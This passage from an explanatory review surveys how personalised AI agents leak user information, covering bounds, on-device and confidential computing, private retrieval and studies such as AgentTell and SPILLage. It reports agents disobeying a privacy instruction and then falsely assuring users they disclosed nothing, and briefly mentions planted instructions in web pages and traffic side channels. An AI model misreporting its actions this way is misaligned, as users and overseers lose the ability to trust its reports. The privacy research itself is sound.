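For the hotel at zero leakage, g is 0. The upper bound on h is 0.69 bits, and one of Zamani and colleagues' lower bounds is H(Y) − H(S), or 0.41 bits. Their exact formula for two-valued preferences gives an h of 0.52 bits, out of the 0.88 bits of information about who needs a fridge.

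Of the 90 guests without diabetes, 20 need a fridge. The assistant can reach 0.52 bits by requesting one for each of those 20 and for the same proportion, two in nine, of the ten guests with diabetes, chosen at random. Requests are then equally common in both groups, so a request doesn't reveal whether a guest has diabetes. But on average nearly eight of the ten guests with diabetes have nowhere to keep their insulin.

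The table compares the policies. It counts fridges as well as bits, because the bits alone hide who goes without.

| What the assistant does | Guests with diabetes who get a fridge (of 10) | Others who need one and get it (of 20) | Unneeded fridges | Leakage about diabetes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests fridges and gives the reason | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Requests fridges without a reason | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.19 |
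| Requests none for guests with diabetes | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Requests them for two in nine guests with diabetes | 2.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests a fridge for everyone | 10 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

If every guest who needs a fridge must get one, the only way to reveal nothing about who needs one is to request a fridge for everybody. Whether that is reasonable depends on what 70 unneeded fridges cost, which can't be calculated from any measure of information.

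The comparison of g and h also complicates the usual advice to store less. An assistant can use the diagnosis to disguise its requests to the hotel only if it keeps the diagnosis, which exposes it to anyone who breaks into the assistant's memory.

A limit above zero also needs care, because mutual information is an average. One of Zamani and colleagues' constructions uses up an allowance of ε by revealing the private fact outright with probability ε/H(S) and otherwise adding nothing. At the hotel, an allowance of 0.05 bits would mean disclosing whether they have diabetes for about 11% of guests. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Per-letter Privacy Constraints and Non-zero Leakage* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) instead applies the limit to every possible output, so that no single message may shift the observer's estimate by more than a set amount. This is closer to what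 a guest would want, because a low average doesn't protect the guests whose diagnosis the hotel learns.

### Clicks that help without exposing the user

The theory allows for disclosures that are useful without reducing privacy, and for others that only do harm. Guerraoui, Kermarrec and Taziki (2017), in *The Utility and Privacy Effects of a Click*, counted both kinds in MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. They treated each rating as a click to like or dislike a film, and calculated how it affected the user's recommendations and privacy.

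Their measure of usefulness is how closely a profile matches majority taste, since a recommender has more data to draw on when a user resembles many others. In MovieLens, this score correlated at 0.66 to 0.68 with the accuracy of two standard recommenders. Their measure of exposure is how improbable the whole profile would look to someone who knew only each film's public statistics. By this measure, liking a film makes a user less exposed only if more people have liked it than left it unrated. Liking an obscure film therefore increases exposure, though liking something as popular as *Game of Thrones* may reduce it.

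Most clicks (77.6%) helped on one measure and harmed the other, while 5.9% helped both and 16.4% harmed both. Guerraoui and colleagues simulated users who cancelled the clicks that harmed both, or reversed them where a false answer would improve privacy. An attacker who used fake accounts to reconstruct profiles was right 56% of the time instead of 82%, while recommendation precision fell only from 28.9% to 27.0%.

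The small loss of precision is less reassuring than it looks because Guerraoui and colleagues computed it on the altered clicks, some of which no longer matched what people had liked. Their usefulness score also undervalues honest clicks from users who like what most people dislike.

The study also addresses a narrower problem than the hotel example. It assumes that users trust the recommender and fear only other users, and it measures how unusual a profile is rather than what someone could infer from it. A click on a very popular film might not make a profile unusual, but it could still reveal a political leaning if the film appeals mostly to supporters of one party. The study does show that, at least by these measures, a substantial minority of disclosures bring the user no benefit.

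### Who decides what a task needs

The split between necessary and avoidable leakage is exact once somebody has defined C, but the mathematics doesn't determine how to define it. Suppose the hotel has only 15 fridges for the 30 guests who want one. It now has good reason to ask who needs a fridge for medicine. If C includes whether a guest needs the fridge for medicine, the floor rises from 0.19 to 0.47 bits and the avoidable leakage falls from 0.28 to zero, even though the assistant sends the same message and the hotel learns the same thing from it.

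In He and colleagues' experiments, the designers define C as every field that an automatic checker reads to judge whether the task succeeded, such as a shoe size. A separate table lists what each observer may learn. For example, the merchant may learn the shipping address. This works in a simulation because the designers know what counts as success, but an assistant that handles whatever its user asks for has no such checker.

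The observer could decide what information the task needs, but it benefits from a broad definition. The simulated store's assistant asks about the customer's health, family, work or money, on the grounds that knowing more allows a better match. If an agent treats every question as part of the task, the minimum it must disclose becomes whatever the store chooses to ask for.

Qwen3-8B, the small model in these tests, did not do well when left to judge what to share. In the easier setting, the merchant's distinguishing advantage was 0.62 when the model was told to share only what the task needed, and 0.56 when it was not. In the harder setting, He and colleagues had the model first rewrite the request to keep only the necessary details. The advantage dropped from 0.81 to 0.01, but the success rate fell from 59% to 35% because the rewriting also removed a sixth of the product requirements. A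 more capable model might judge better, but what counts as necessary would still be ambiguous.

That leaves the user, who bears the consequences. Often a task doesn't strictly need the reason for a preference, but knowing it still helps. A kitchen may take more care with shared pans if it knows that a gluten-free order is for someone with coeliac disease. Some customers would disclose the disease in return for that care and others wouldn't, so a fixed definition of C will be wrong for one group. Users may also care more about keeping some facts private than others. Zamani and colleagues study a version of the problem with two private facts, in which the more sensitive one must leak no more than the other.

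But users can't easily judge the floor. Calmon and Fawaz assume that both sides know how the useful data and the private fact correlate. Few guests would guess that asking for a fridge raises the hotel's estimate of diabetes from 10% to 33%, and a hotel chain with years of bookings may know such patterns better than any assistant. One safeguard is to protect a broad set of facts, such as the whole medical record, because a limit on what the hotel learns about the set also covers every fact within it. But a broader set is more likely to include something that correlates with what the task needs, which raises the floor.

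## Who observes the agent, and which observers can be removed

The hotel has to know which rooms need a fridge because its staff put the fridges there. The company that runs the assistant's language model may also see the request, and a network operator may see that the assistant contacted the hotel, but the task doesn't require either of them to see this. How much an agent must leak therefore depends on which observers the task needs. The table lists the observers who might see some information about the dinner order from the first example.

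| Observer | What it sees of a dinner order | What it needs to see for dinner to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The request, the stored preferences in the prompt, and the reply | Nothing, if the model can run on the user's device or in sealed hardware |
| Restaurant | The dish, and usually a name and address | The dish, and a place to hand it over |
| Network operator | Which servers the agent contacts, when, and how much data passes | A destination for each message |
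| Other users of the same system | Traces in shared caches and shared learning | Nothing |
| People near the user | The screen, the conversation and the delivered bag | Nothing |
| Whoever later obtains the logs | Whatever the others recorded | Nothing |

### The model provider

The provider normally sees the most. For each request, it receives the user's words and any stored information the agent adds to the prompt, including facts that have no effect on the order.

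Running the model on the user's device removes the provider as an observer. Siri AI, which Apple began to release in beta in September 2026, partly works this way. According to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*, it processes messages and emails mostly on the phone, and uses cloud servers when a request is too complex for the phone's model.

A model small enough to run on a phone is also weaker. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) compared a small model with a larger one on 2,830 questions whose best answers depended on the asker's history. The small model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.395 out of 1 when it could read this history. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters and running on a server, scored higher even without the history (0.424), and reached 0.492 with it. Running the larger model at home would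 have required 32.4 GB of graphics memory.

Confidential computing runs the large model on a server but tries to stop the company that owns the server from seeing the user's data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes one version. Google issues a secret key only to servers whose hardware has confirmed that they run approved software, a check known as attestation. The user's device connects only to servers that can prove they hold this key, through an encrypted channel that ends inside a protected part of the server. The hardware encrypts the memory in this part, and administrators have no access to it. The model processes the request there, and the system discards the data when the session ends.

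Apple and Meta run similar systems. Apple's Private Cloud Compute started in 2024 on Apple's own chips, and MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported its expansion to Google's data centres in June 2026. What Apple calls its most capable cloud model now runs there on Nvidia processors, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system built on the same kind of protected hardware. Meta began offering Incognito Chat, which uses this system, in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026).

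With these systems, users no longer have to trust the provider's staff, but they must trust the chips and the approved software. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it does not rely on confidential computing alone, because someone with privileged access to a machine might still learn information from the side effects of its computation. Apple therefore publishes its software for outside inspection and keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware it uses. Apple also requires proof from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over.

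The hardware also protects only the computation, and not the order that the assistant then sends to the restaurant.

### Removing details from the prompt

A user can also take sensitive details out of a request before it leaves the device. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a small local model that finds the sensitive statements and decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one. When the server's answer comes back, the model restores the missing details where they matter.

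Whether removing a detail does harm depends on the request. Liu and colleagues used a separate model to score answers before and after removing one statement. When users wanted a specific task done, removing information about their relationships lowered the average score by 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. Replacing the health information with made-up details was far worse than leaving it out, because the server based its answer on them. In conversations where users wanted personal support, a made-up health detail worked slightly better than leaving the information out, because it kept the reply sympathetic.

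Removing a single statement may also hide little. Someone who deletes the statement that they spend their evenings studying, but leaves in that they are a student, still reveals nearly the same thing.

Even when Liu and colleagues set their model to put privacy first, 40.5% of the sensitive statements remained in the prompts. The model had missed most of these, as it detected only 72.7% of all sensitive statements. It deliberately kept about a sixth of those it detected. Sanitising prompts therefore reduces the sensitive information the provider sees but doesn't eliminate it, and the details that the answer depends on are the hardest to remove.

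### A server's draft and a private editor

Salemi's own method divides the writing between two models. The server model receives the question but no information about the user, and drafts the next ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small model on the user's device, with access to the relevant parts of the user's history, checks the tokens in order. It accepts a token if it rates that token at least a twentieth as likely as its first choice. At the first rejection, it replaces the token with its own choice and discards the rest of the draft. It then masks identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers and returns the corrected text to the server, which continues from there.

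With the two models from the earlier comparison, this method scored 0.462, although the small model wrote only 9.2% of the text. Salemi reports that the method achieves 90.3 to 95.7% of the quality of a server that receives the user's history. Most of that quality does not depend on the history, because a server that knew nothing about the user already reached 86% with these models. The method kept 56% of the improvement that came from sending the history to the server, and 43% with a pair of Google's Gemma models.

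Salemi tested what the provider could infer by giving an attacking language model the question and the finished answer in 200 cases. In each case, the model had to pick the correct value of one user attribute, such as occupation, religion or political leaning, from five options, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| What the provider receives | Attacker picks the right attribute |
|---|---|
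| Nothing | 20% |
| The question only | 55% |
| The question and the device's corrections | 58.5% |
| The question and the user's history | 100% |

The corrections added 3.5 percentage points, or seven cases out of 200, which is about the size of the sampling error. Nearly all the leakage came from the question itself. Rewording the questions made little difference, so the attacker was relying on what people asked rather than how they worded it.

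The test may understate what the corrections reveal. A real provider knows its own drafts, so it can see where the device changed them, and it could write drafts to test for a particular trait. In one of Salemi's examples, the device replaced a generic opening with one that reflected the user's past successes and heavy coursework, and the server had to read that text to continue. Liu and colleagues' design avoids this by restoring personal details only after the server has finished, but the server then can't use them in the rest of its answer.

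### Seeing a choice without knowing whose it is

A website, shop or person that carries out a request sees the action, and that action can reveal much more than the task needs. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' choices on a website gave away a private fact in 61.1% of sessions, although a neutral option was always available.

A shop has to see what the agent chose, but it often doesn't need to know for whom. An action is unlinkable if an observer can't connect it to a person or to that person's other actions. Google's system makes requests to its model unlinkable. The user's device proves to one server that it has valid credentials and gets an anonymous token in return. The device then sends the encrypted request through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the device's network address but can't read the request. The model server can read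 the request and check the token, but it doesn't receive the address or the account.

Suppose 100 people with independent, equally likely diets order dinner in this way and collect it without giving their names. The restaurant sees how many orders each dish received. Even if it knows who the 100 people are, these totals tell it the same thing about each of them. On average it learns about 0.02 bits about any named person's diet, instead of 2, and everyone still gets the right dish. The minimum of 2G² nats still holds because it concerns the preference of whoever placed a given order, which the restaurant learns in full without learning who placed the order.

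Unlinkability fails when something else in the observer's view identifies the user, such as a delivery address, a bank card or the request itself. When Salemi asked an attacker to match a question to one of several randomly chosen users' histories, the attacker succeeded almost every time from the question alone. Accuracy fell to 22.5%, close to chance, only when all five candidates had similar histories. Timing can also link a request to its sender. NCC Group (2025) audited Google's system and found that timing in the relay might unmask a targeted user under particular conditions, though it rated the flaw as hard to exploit. A pseudonym that someone keeps for years also builds up a history that can identify them.

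### Supplying an item without learning which one

A supplier of digital items does not need to learn which item it is supplying. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have known how to fetch a record from a database without its operator learning which one, a technique called private information retrieval.

One simple version needs two servers that hold the same records and don't share the requests they receive. Suppose the user's phone wants recipe 3 out of four. It makes a random list by giving each recipe a separate 50% chance of being included, and sends that list, say recipes 1 and 4, to server A. It sends server B the same list with recipe 3 added, or removed if it was already there. In this case, server B receives the list 1, 3 and 4.

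Each server merges the recipes on its list into one file using exclusive-or, an operation in which two copies of the same data cancel out. The phone merges the two files the same way, so recipes 1 and 4 cancel and recipe 3 is left.

Each server receives a list that looks like four fair coin tosses, whichever recipe the phone is fetching. The list carries 0 bits of information about the choice, yet the user always gets the right recipe. An agent could therefore adapt perfectly to its user's taste without revealing anything about it to either supplier.

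With only one server, the phone can use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. The phone sends an encrypted 1 for the recipe it wants and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. The server multiplies each recipe by its encrypted number and adds up the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the chosen recipe. Privacy depends on nobody breaking the encryption, whereas in the two-server version it depends on the servers not comparing lists.

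Hiding the user's choice this way takes extra computation. In the two-server version, each server must process about half its records for every request, even if the user wants one short file. A single server must process all of them, because skipping a record would show that the user hadn't chosen it. Preparing the database in advance can reduce this work. In principle, homomorphic encryption could let a provider run a language model on a question it can't read, but Salemi notes that it often makes the computation over 1,000 times slower and that no major provider offers it.

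Private retrieval works because a server can easily do the same work whichever record the user wants, and because copying a file doesn't use it up. A kitchen can't combine four dinners into a parcel from which the customer can extract only the one they want. The closest equivalent is to order all four dishes and waste three.

An airline has to mark a booked seat as taken so that nobody else can book it, and that change shows which seat was chosen. Even if software could hide the change until departure, the passenger would then reveal the choice by sitting in the seat. Digital sales can also reveal what was bought, for example if each item has its own price and the seller sees the payment.

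### Observers on the network

Encryption hides the content of an agent's messages, but the network still has to deliver them. An internet provider, an employer or the operator of a café's wifi can often see which sites the agent contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges with them.

Moving an agent onto the user's device can expose more to someone watching the user's network. With a cloud agent, the home network carries only the conversation with the provider, whereas a local agent contacts every site through that network. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that visited 70 to 140 domains for each question. An attacker who saw only the domains could reconstruct questions that scored 0.77 out of 1 for matching the purpose of the originals. After seven sessions, the attacker could infer up to 19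 of a simulated user's 32 traits with high accuracy. Health insurance status was the easiest trait to infer.

The attack assumes that the observer can read the domain names. A virtual private network (VPN) or the anonymity network Tor would hide them, though the VPN's operator would then see them. Jeong and colleagues also had the agent research made-up questions as decoys alongside the real one. Five decoys lowered the attacker's score from 0.77 to 0.57 but multiplied the agent's work.

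Visiting fewer sites was a more efficient defence. When the agent visited a tenth as many sites, a language model judging its reports scored them 8.54 instead of 8.55, while the attacker's score fell to 0.61. Most of the visits in this test were therefore avoidable, since they revealed more about the user to the network while barely improving the reports.

Cloud assistants also leak information to the network through the size and timing of their encrypted replies. They usually send a reply a few words at a time, and encryption preserves the approximate size of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded these patterns for 28 models and trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 others. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20% of such conversations without false alarms,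 even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on this topic. This projection extrapolates from a laboratory test with a single topic, and real traffic is messier. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), which studies agents that browse websites for simulated people, reports that packet sizes and timing can also reveal how someone browses.

McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding, sending words in larger groups, and mixing in fake packets. All three made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI and Microsoft have added padding since learning of the problem. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would protect users far better, because the traffic would look the same whatever the reply. However, it would use more bandwidth and slow the replies down.

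### Other users, people nearby and old logs

One user of a shared system can sometimes find out what another has asked. Many services cache the results of processing one prompt and reuse them when a similar prompt arrives. Replies that use the cache come back faster, so an attacker can send guesses and time the replies to see which ones match. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent this but would save less work.

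A system that learns from everybody can also reveal one person's tastes through what it recommends to others. The fake accounts in Guerraoui and colleagues' simulation exploited this. Joint differential privacy counters it by adding randomness, so that any one person's data barely affects what all the other users receive.

People near the user may read the screen, overhear a spoken reply or notice which dinner arrives. Encryption can't help with this, since the user needs the reply in readable form, but better design sometimes can. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that Meta plans a feature called Sidechat, which will help a user within a WhatsApp conversation without showing its replies to the other participants.

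Anyone who later obtains an observer's logs, such as an employee, a thief or a court, can see what the observer recorded. Someone with the logs of both the restaurant and the card company can combine them. Logs can also reach the public by accident. Meta suspended a sharing feature of its personal agent, Muse, after researchers found that shared links could expose sensitive information, Observer reported.

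The surest protection is to keep no log. Meta's servers don't save Incognito Chats, so users can't look them up later either. An assistant without logs can still adapt if the user's device supplies the history each time. Google's protected system used to erase everything at the end of each task. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that the company now plans to add a lasting memory, with encryption keys that only the user's devices hold, so someone who copied the stored data could not read it without a key.

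### Two meanings of "inherent"

People who call the trade-off between personalisation and privacy inherent may mean one of two things. The first is that an agent cannot hide its adaptation from a party whose own actions must vary with the user's preferences. This is true, and no advance in encryption will change it. But it does not apply to a server that can treat every request alike, and even a party that must act on a preference may not know whose it is.

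A personalised agent does not have to reveal preferences to everyone who runs it, carries its traffic or stores its records. What most of these parties see today depends on how companies have built their services. Large models run in data centres because they don't fit on phones, replies arrive word by word because users dislike waiting, and agents visit dozens of sites that add nothing to their reports. Changing these arrangements can make an agent more expensive, slower or less capable, and homomorphic encryption is still impractical for these reasons. Visiting a tenth as many sites had almost no drawback for the research agents that Jeong and colleagues tested.

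## What websites and shops learn from an agent's choices

A website's operator can observe more of an agent's behaviour than someone monitoring the network can, because the operator can record which of the site's links, filters and buttons the agent uses. Suppose a site for professionals has separate collections of articles for clinicians, developers and educators, and a page of general resources. When an agent opens the clinicians' collection, the browser has to request that page, and the operator can log the request. If the agent chose the collection to suit its user, the operator can guess that the user works in healthcare, even though the agent hasn't typed anything about them.

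One choice among these four options reveals at most 2 bits of information about the user. But a site can offer a series of choices, and *Actions Speak Louder than Words* reports that a site can recover much of a user's profile by arranging its options to reveal it.

### Facts that an agent carries between sites

Browsers already limit what websites can learn from one another, mainly through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (such as https), host name and port number, which usually means a single website. The policy stops a script on one origin from reading data that belongs to another, so a script on a shop's page cannot read the bank account page that the user has open in another tab.

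When an agent visits a user's bank and then a shop, what it read at the bank stays in its session history, and the model uses that history to decide what to do at the shop. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five browsers with built-in agents and found that they frequently copied private data from one site to another, both in ordinary use and when an attacker had planted instructions in a page. Wang and colleagues propose labelling each piece of data with its origin and asking the user for permission before the agent writes it to a different site. This stopped all the violations in their tests and added between 2 and 6% to the running time.

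That check covers only the data an agent writes, so it would miss an agent that opens the clinicians' collection because of a job title it read on another site.

### Oversharing on live shopping sites

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on the live websites of Amazon and eBay. The paper defines oversharing as an agent's actions disclosing something about the user that the task does not require. An agent can overshare through content (what it types) or behaviour (what it clicks or scrolls through). In either case, the disclosure can be explicit, or it can be implicit, with the site left to infer the fact. In the paper's running example, a user wants glucose test strips and has also mentioned a recent divorce.

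The counts in the table are for OpenAI's GPT-4o running in Browser-Use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser.

| Kind of oversharing | Example | Cases on Amazon | Cases on eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | Searches for test strips "for recently divorced women" | 182 | 58 |
| Implicit content | Searches for test strips for a single mother | 325 | 62 |
| Explicit behaviour | Clicks a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | 905 | 28 |
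| Implicit behaviour | Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers | 45 | 58 |

Each of the 180 tasks mixed a shopping request with personal background, in the form of a chat, a forwarded email or a direct request. Roh and colleagues ran every task with each combination of three OpenAI models and two programs for operating a browser, for 1,080 runs in total. They had labelled each fact about the invented shoppers as relevant or irrelevant, and another model checked every step for disclosures of irrelevant facts.

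The study's headline finding is that agents overshared about five times as often through behaviour as through content. This figure comes from the explicit cases on Amazon in the table, 905 through behaviour and 182 through content. Including implicit cases lowers that ratio to less than 2, because most of the implicit disclosures there came from typing. Explicit oversharing was also more common through behaviour in ten of the other eleven combinations of site, model and program, but the ratio varied from less than 2 to more than 50. The exception was GPT-4o with Browser-Use on eBay. Over all twelve combinations together, the ratio for explicit cases was about 3.5.

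Filtering what an agent types would therefore miss much of what it discloses, though how much depends on the site. In He and colleagues' simulated shop, almost everything the merchant could infer came from the agent's messages to the store's assistant, which asked customers about themselves.

The counts are only a rough guide to what a shop learns. If an agent clicks the same revealing filter ten times, that counts as ten cases, although the shop learns little from the later clicks. The checking model also read the agent's notes and plans, which a shop cannot see, so it may have counted some facts that the agent never revealed.

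Some of the facts classed as irrelevant were things the user had asked for. One shopper wanted test strips with Bluetooth that would sync with an iPhone, but the designers had classed Bluetooth as irrelevant, so clicking on a Bluetooth product counted as oversharing. This labelling also weakens the study's most encouraging result. Task success rose by up to 17.9 percentage points when Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant facts before the agent started, and they conclude that privacy and usefulness are aligned. But an agent that is never told about Bluetooth can report success after finding strips without it, because in Browser-Use the agent's own model determined whether it had succeeded.

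In a small trial with 13 shoppers, the rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0% when the agent was told to ignore irrelevant information.

Some commercial products did much better. Roh and colleagues tried ten prompts on three products and inspected the results by hand. Brave's AI browser and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas completed the tasks without disclosing any irrelevant facts, but Perplexity's Comet pasted an entire forwarded email, including the user's name, medication and employer, into the search box of a directory of therapists.

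### Leaks when a general option was available

Shahriar and colleagues designed AgentTell to test whether agents disclose facts through their choices even when the task doesn't require it. In each main session, the agent visits two websites. On the first, it does a small job that exposes it to a private fact, such as checking the user's role in their trade union. On the second, it might register the user for a community event. The event page lets people register through a union, a political party, a congregation or a legal-aid clinic, or without an organisation, and every option completes the registration. The user has also told the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

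AgentTell has 20 scenarios, each with its own kind of secret and its own second page. Each scenario has five versions of the first job, for 100 tasks in total. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, used the same browser program in 9,760 sessions. Agents that held a secret chose the matching option 61.1% of the time. The rate ranged from 56.6% for Gemini to 69.9% for GPT-5.6.

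An agent might choose the union option for an unrelated reason, such as a tendency to click whatever comes first. To check for this, Shahriar and colleagues ran, among other tests, 1,980 control sessions in which agents went straight to the second site without learning a secret. These agents chose a general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had learned a secret.

The main sessions also rotated the secrets, so different users had different secrets on the same page. Agents chose a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched the user's secret, but in only 1.2% when the user had a different one. The page shuffled its options every time, and an agent that always clicked in the same position would have matched the secret in about 17.9% of sessions. On a page with four equally likely secrets, these averages imply that a site could infer the user's secret from a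 specific choice and be right about 94% of the time.

In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote in its notes, before reaching the second site, that it would not share what it had learnt. It still revealed the secret in 56.7% of those sessions, compared with 62.1% of the remaining sessions.

Many agents also misinformed the user. In 34.5% of the sessions in which an agent leaked a secret, it told the user in its final message, without qualification, that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. In one session, Claude opened a help guide for Premium subscribers, then told the user that it had used the plan name only internally, to pick the right guide. But the site had logged the request for that guide, which revealed the user's plan. Users don't normally see such logs, so they couldn't tell that the assurance was false.

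These agents seem to have treated only words as disclosure. In other sessions, the models recognised that a click could also disclose information. Gemini, for example, reasoned that opening the guide for the user's plan would reveal the plan, and chose the general help centre. In 840 sessions, an agent noted the secret and then chose a general option. In all but one of these, its reasoning on the second site cited the privacy instruction. A model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted, but it shows that these models could recognise the problem.

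### Which secrets leaked most

Leakage varied greatly with the kind of secret. Each score in this table is the percentage of sessions in which agents that held the secret chose the matching option, minus the same percentage for agents without the secret. Scores are averaged over the six models.

| What the choice would reveal | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Subscription plan | 95.6 |
| Occupation | 90.7 |
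| Recent life event, such as a bereavement or redundancy | 80.6 |
| Membership of a union, party, congregation or legal-aid clinic | 57.5 |
| Sensitive topic that the user has been reading about | 56.4 |
| Account with a dating, betting, recovery or debt-advice service | 10.0 |
| Health provider | 2.8 |
| Bank | 2.6 |

The last three rows concern accounts the user holds elsewhere, which the privacy instruction explicitly mentions. In these scenarios, choosing the specific option meant importing data from the other account or paying through it, so the disclosure was easier to recognise. Claude declined to import a user's health records for this reason and entered the details by hand. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents readily revealed which company handled the user's sign-in, with a score of 84.9.

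In the thirteen scenarios that allow a comparison, the first job also affected the average score, which was 70.7 when the job required the agent to identify or use the secret and 32.0 when it did not. Agents had written the secret in their notes in 93.3% of sessions where the job required it and 25.5% of sessions where it did not. Once the secret was in their notes, agents in both groups revealed it more than 80% of the time.

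In two sessions with the Chinese model Qwen, the first task affected how it later registered the user. In one, Qwen had to find out whose members' list the user was on, so it recorded the union's name and later registered the user through the union. In the other, it had to calculate next year's union dues, recorded only the amounts, and registered the user as an individual. Shahriar and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent carries from one task to the next, though erasing everything would break tasks that depend on earlier information.

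### Why these leaks are not evidence of a necessary trade-off

An agent could complete every AgentTell task by choosing a general option, so by the test's own measure of success the minimum leakage was zero, as it was for the menu with a stew that suited everybody. All the leakage that AgentTell measured was therefore avoidable, and its results do not show that useful agents have to give up their users' privacy. In principle, training agents to act the same whatever the secret could remove the leakage without lowering their success rate.

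However, the options were equally good only because Shahriar and colleagues designed them that way. Their pages were simple and synthetic, and a click led to little more than a message confirming the choice. On a real site, the Premium guide might answer a question straight away, while the general help centre might leave the user searching. We can't tell from the control sessions whether a general option would serve users just as well, because an agent that knows nothing about its user has no better option to choose.

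Many of the instructions for the second site also asked for a tailored choice, such as the guide that "applies to them" or the resources "most relevant to them". An agent that opened the clinicians' collection followed this instruction but broke the explicit request about privacy, even though the test gave it a harmless alternative. However, the results are weak evidence of how agents would behave if respecting privacy had a real drawback.

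When a specific option serves the user better, the agent may have to reveal something about the user to get that benefit, and users may well accept this. For example, someone who asks a support service for help after a bereavement will usually have to mention the bereavement at some point. In other cases, the site may already have the information. A help centre with a guide for each subscription plan often belongs to the company that sold the plan. AgentTell excludes such cases by counting a fact as secret only if the second site doesn't already have it.

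### A buyer's questions can reveal the budget

An agent sometimes leaks information because it represents its user well. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one agent shop for headphones and another act as the seller. They gave the buying agent a description of a consumer, such as a graduate student with little money or a serious audiophile, but no budget. They had assigned each description a maximum price, from $50 to $500, which neither agent saw. A third model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

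Each extra dollar in the assigned price raised the estimate by about a dollar, and the average error was $48. Removing every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversation only reduced the effect to 93 cents. The student's agent still debated whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to a price of $400. When agents were given a numerical budget to keep secret and no description of the buyer, the effect fell to 21 cents.

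A single small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, which may have made the buyer's signals easier to read. The designers also assigned the prices using their own judgement of what such people would pay. Still, the experiment identifies a kind of leakage that an agent cannot avoid just by leaving out personal details, and a seller could use it to charge some customers more.

Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions to the agent cannot prevent this. Their evidence is that editing the conversation afterwards barely changed the estimates, but telling an agent to ask the same questions for every buyer is a different measure. An agent could request full details of all five models in stock and compare them privately, without reacting to any price. The seller would then learn much less from the conversation, although the purchase would still show that the buyer was willing to pay at least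 the price charged.

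## What readers can infer from a personalised assistant's replies

In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, a model estimated a shopper's budget from a conversation that never stated one. Researchers call it attribute inference when a reader combines cues in a text with general knowledge to guess something unstated about a person. When an assistant writes emails and messages for its user, anyone who receives them can make such guesses about the user.

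Readers can combine cues that may each be weak on their own. Suppose that one guest in 50 at a company dinner is pregnant, and one guest's assistant asks for a non-alcoholic drink. If this request is four times as common among pregnant guests as among others, the odds that the guest is pregnant rise from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 8%. The assistant also asks whether the cheese is pasteurised, a question 60 times as common among pregnant guests. If the request and the question are otherwise unrelated, the odds rise to 240:49 and the probability to 83%, although neither mentions pregnancy.

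### From Facebook likes to language models

Attribute inference is older than language models. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) applied standard statistical methods to the Facebook likes of over 58,000 volunteers. Their model could tell Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and gay men from straight men in 88%. To build it, they needed thousands of people whose traits they already knew.

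A snooper can use a ready-made language model to infer personal details from text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave such models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, such as location and income. GPT-4 correctly placed one user in Melbourne because they had complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with the city. The best accuracy was about 85% for a first guess and 95% for three guesses. Anonymisation tools didn't prevent the inferences, because the models could still use details such as regional slang.

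*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a model on 240 synthetic conversations about mental health. The model inferred an average of nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right for 80.4% of the demographic and socioeconomic attributes it inferred and 74.6% of those about mental health.

In all these cases, the clues came from what people themselves had written or clicked. An assistant, however, writes on its user's behalf and can draw on memories that the recipient has never seen. Those memories often include medical details. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of real health conversations with ChatGPT, reports that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic information.

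### Facts that the assistant states

The simplest way for an assistant to reveal a fact is to state it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether Gemini would include what it remembered about invented users in emails to other people. In this proof of concept, which used content written to provoke a leak, the leakage rate was 31.9%.

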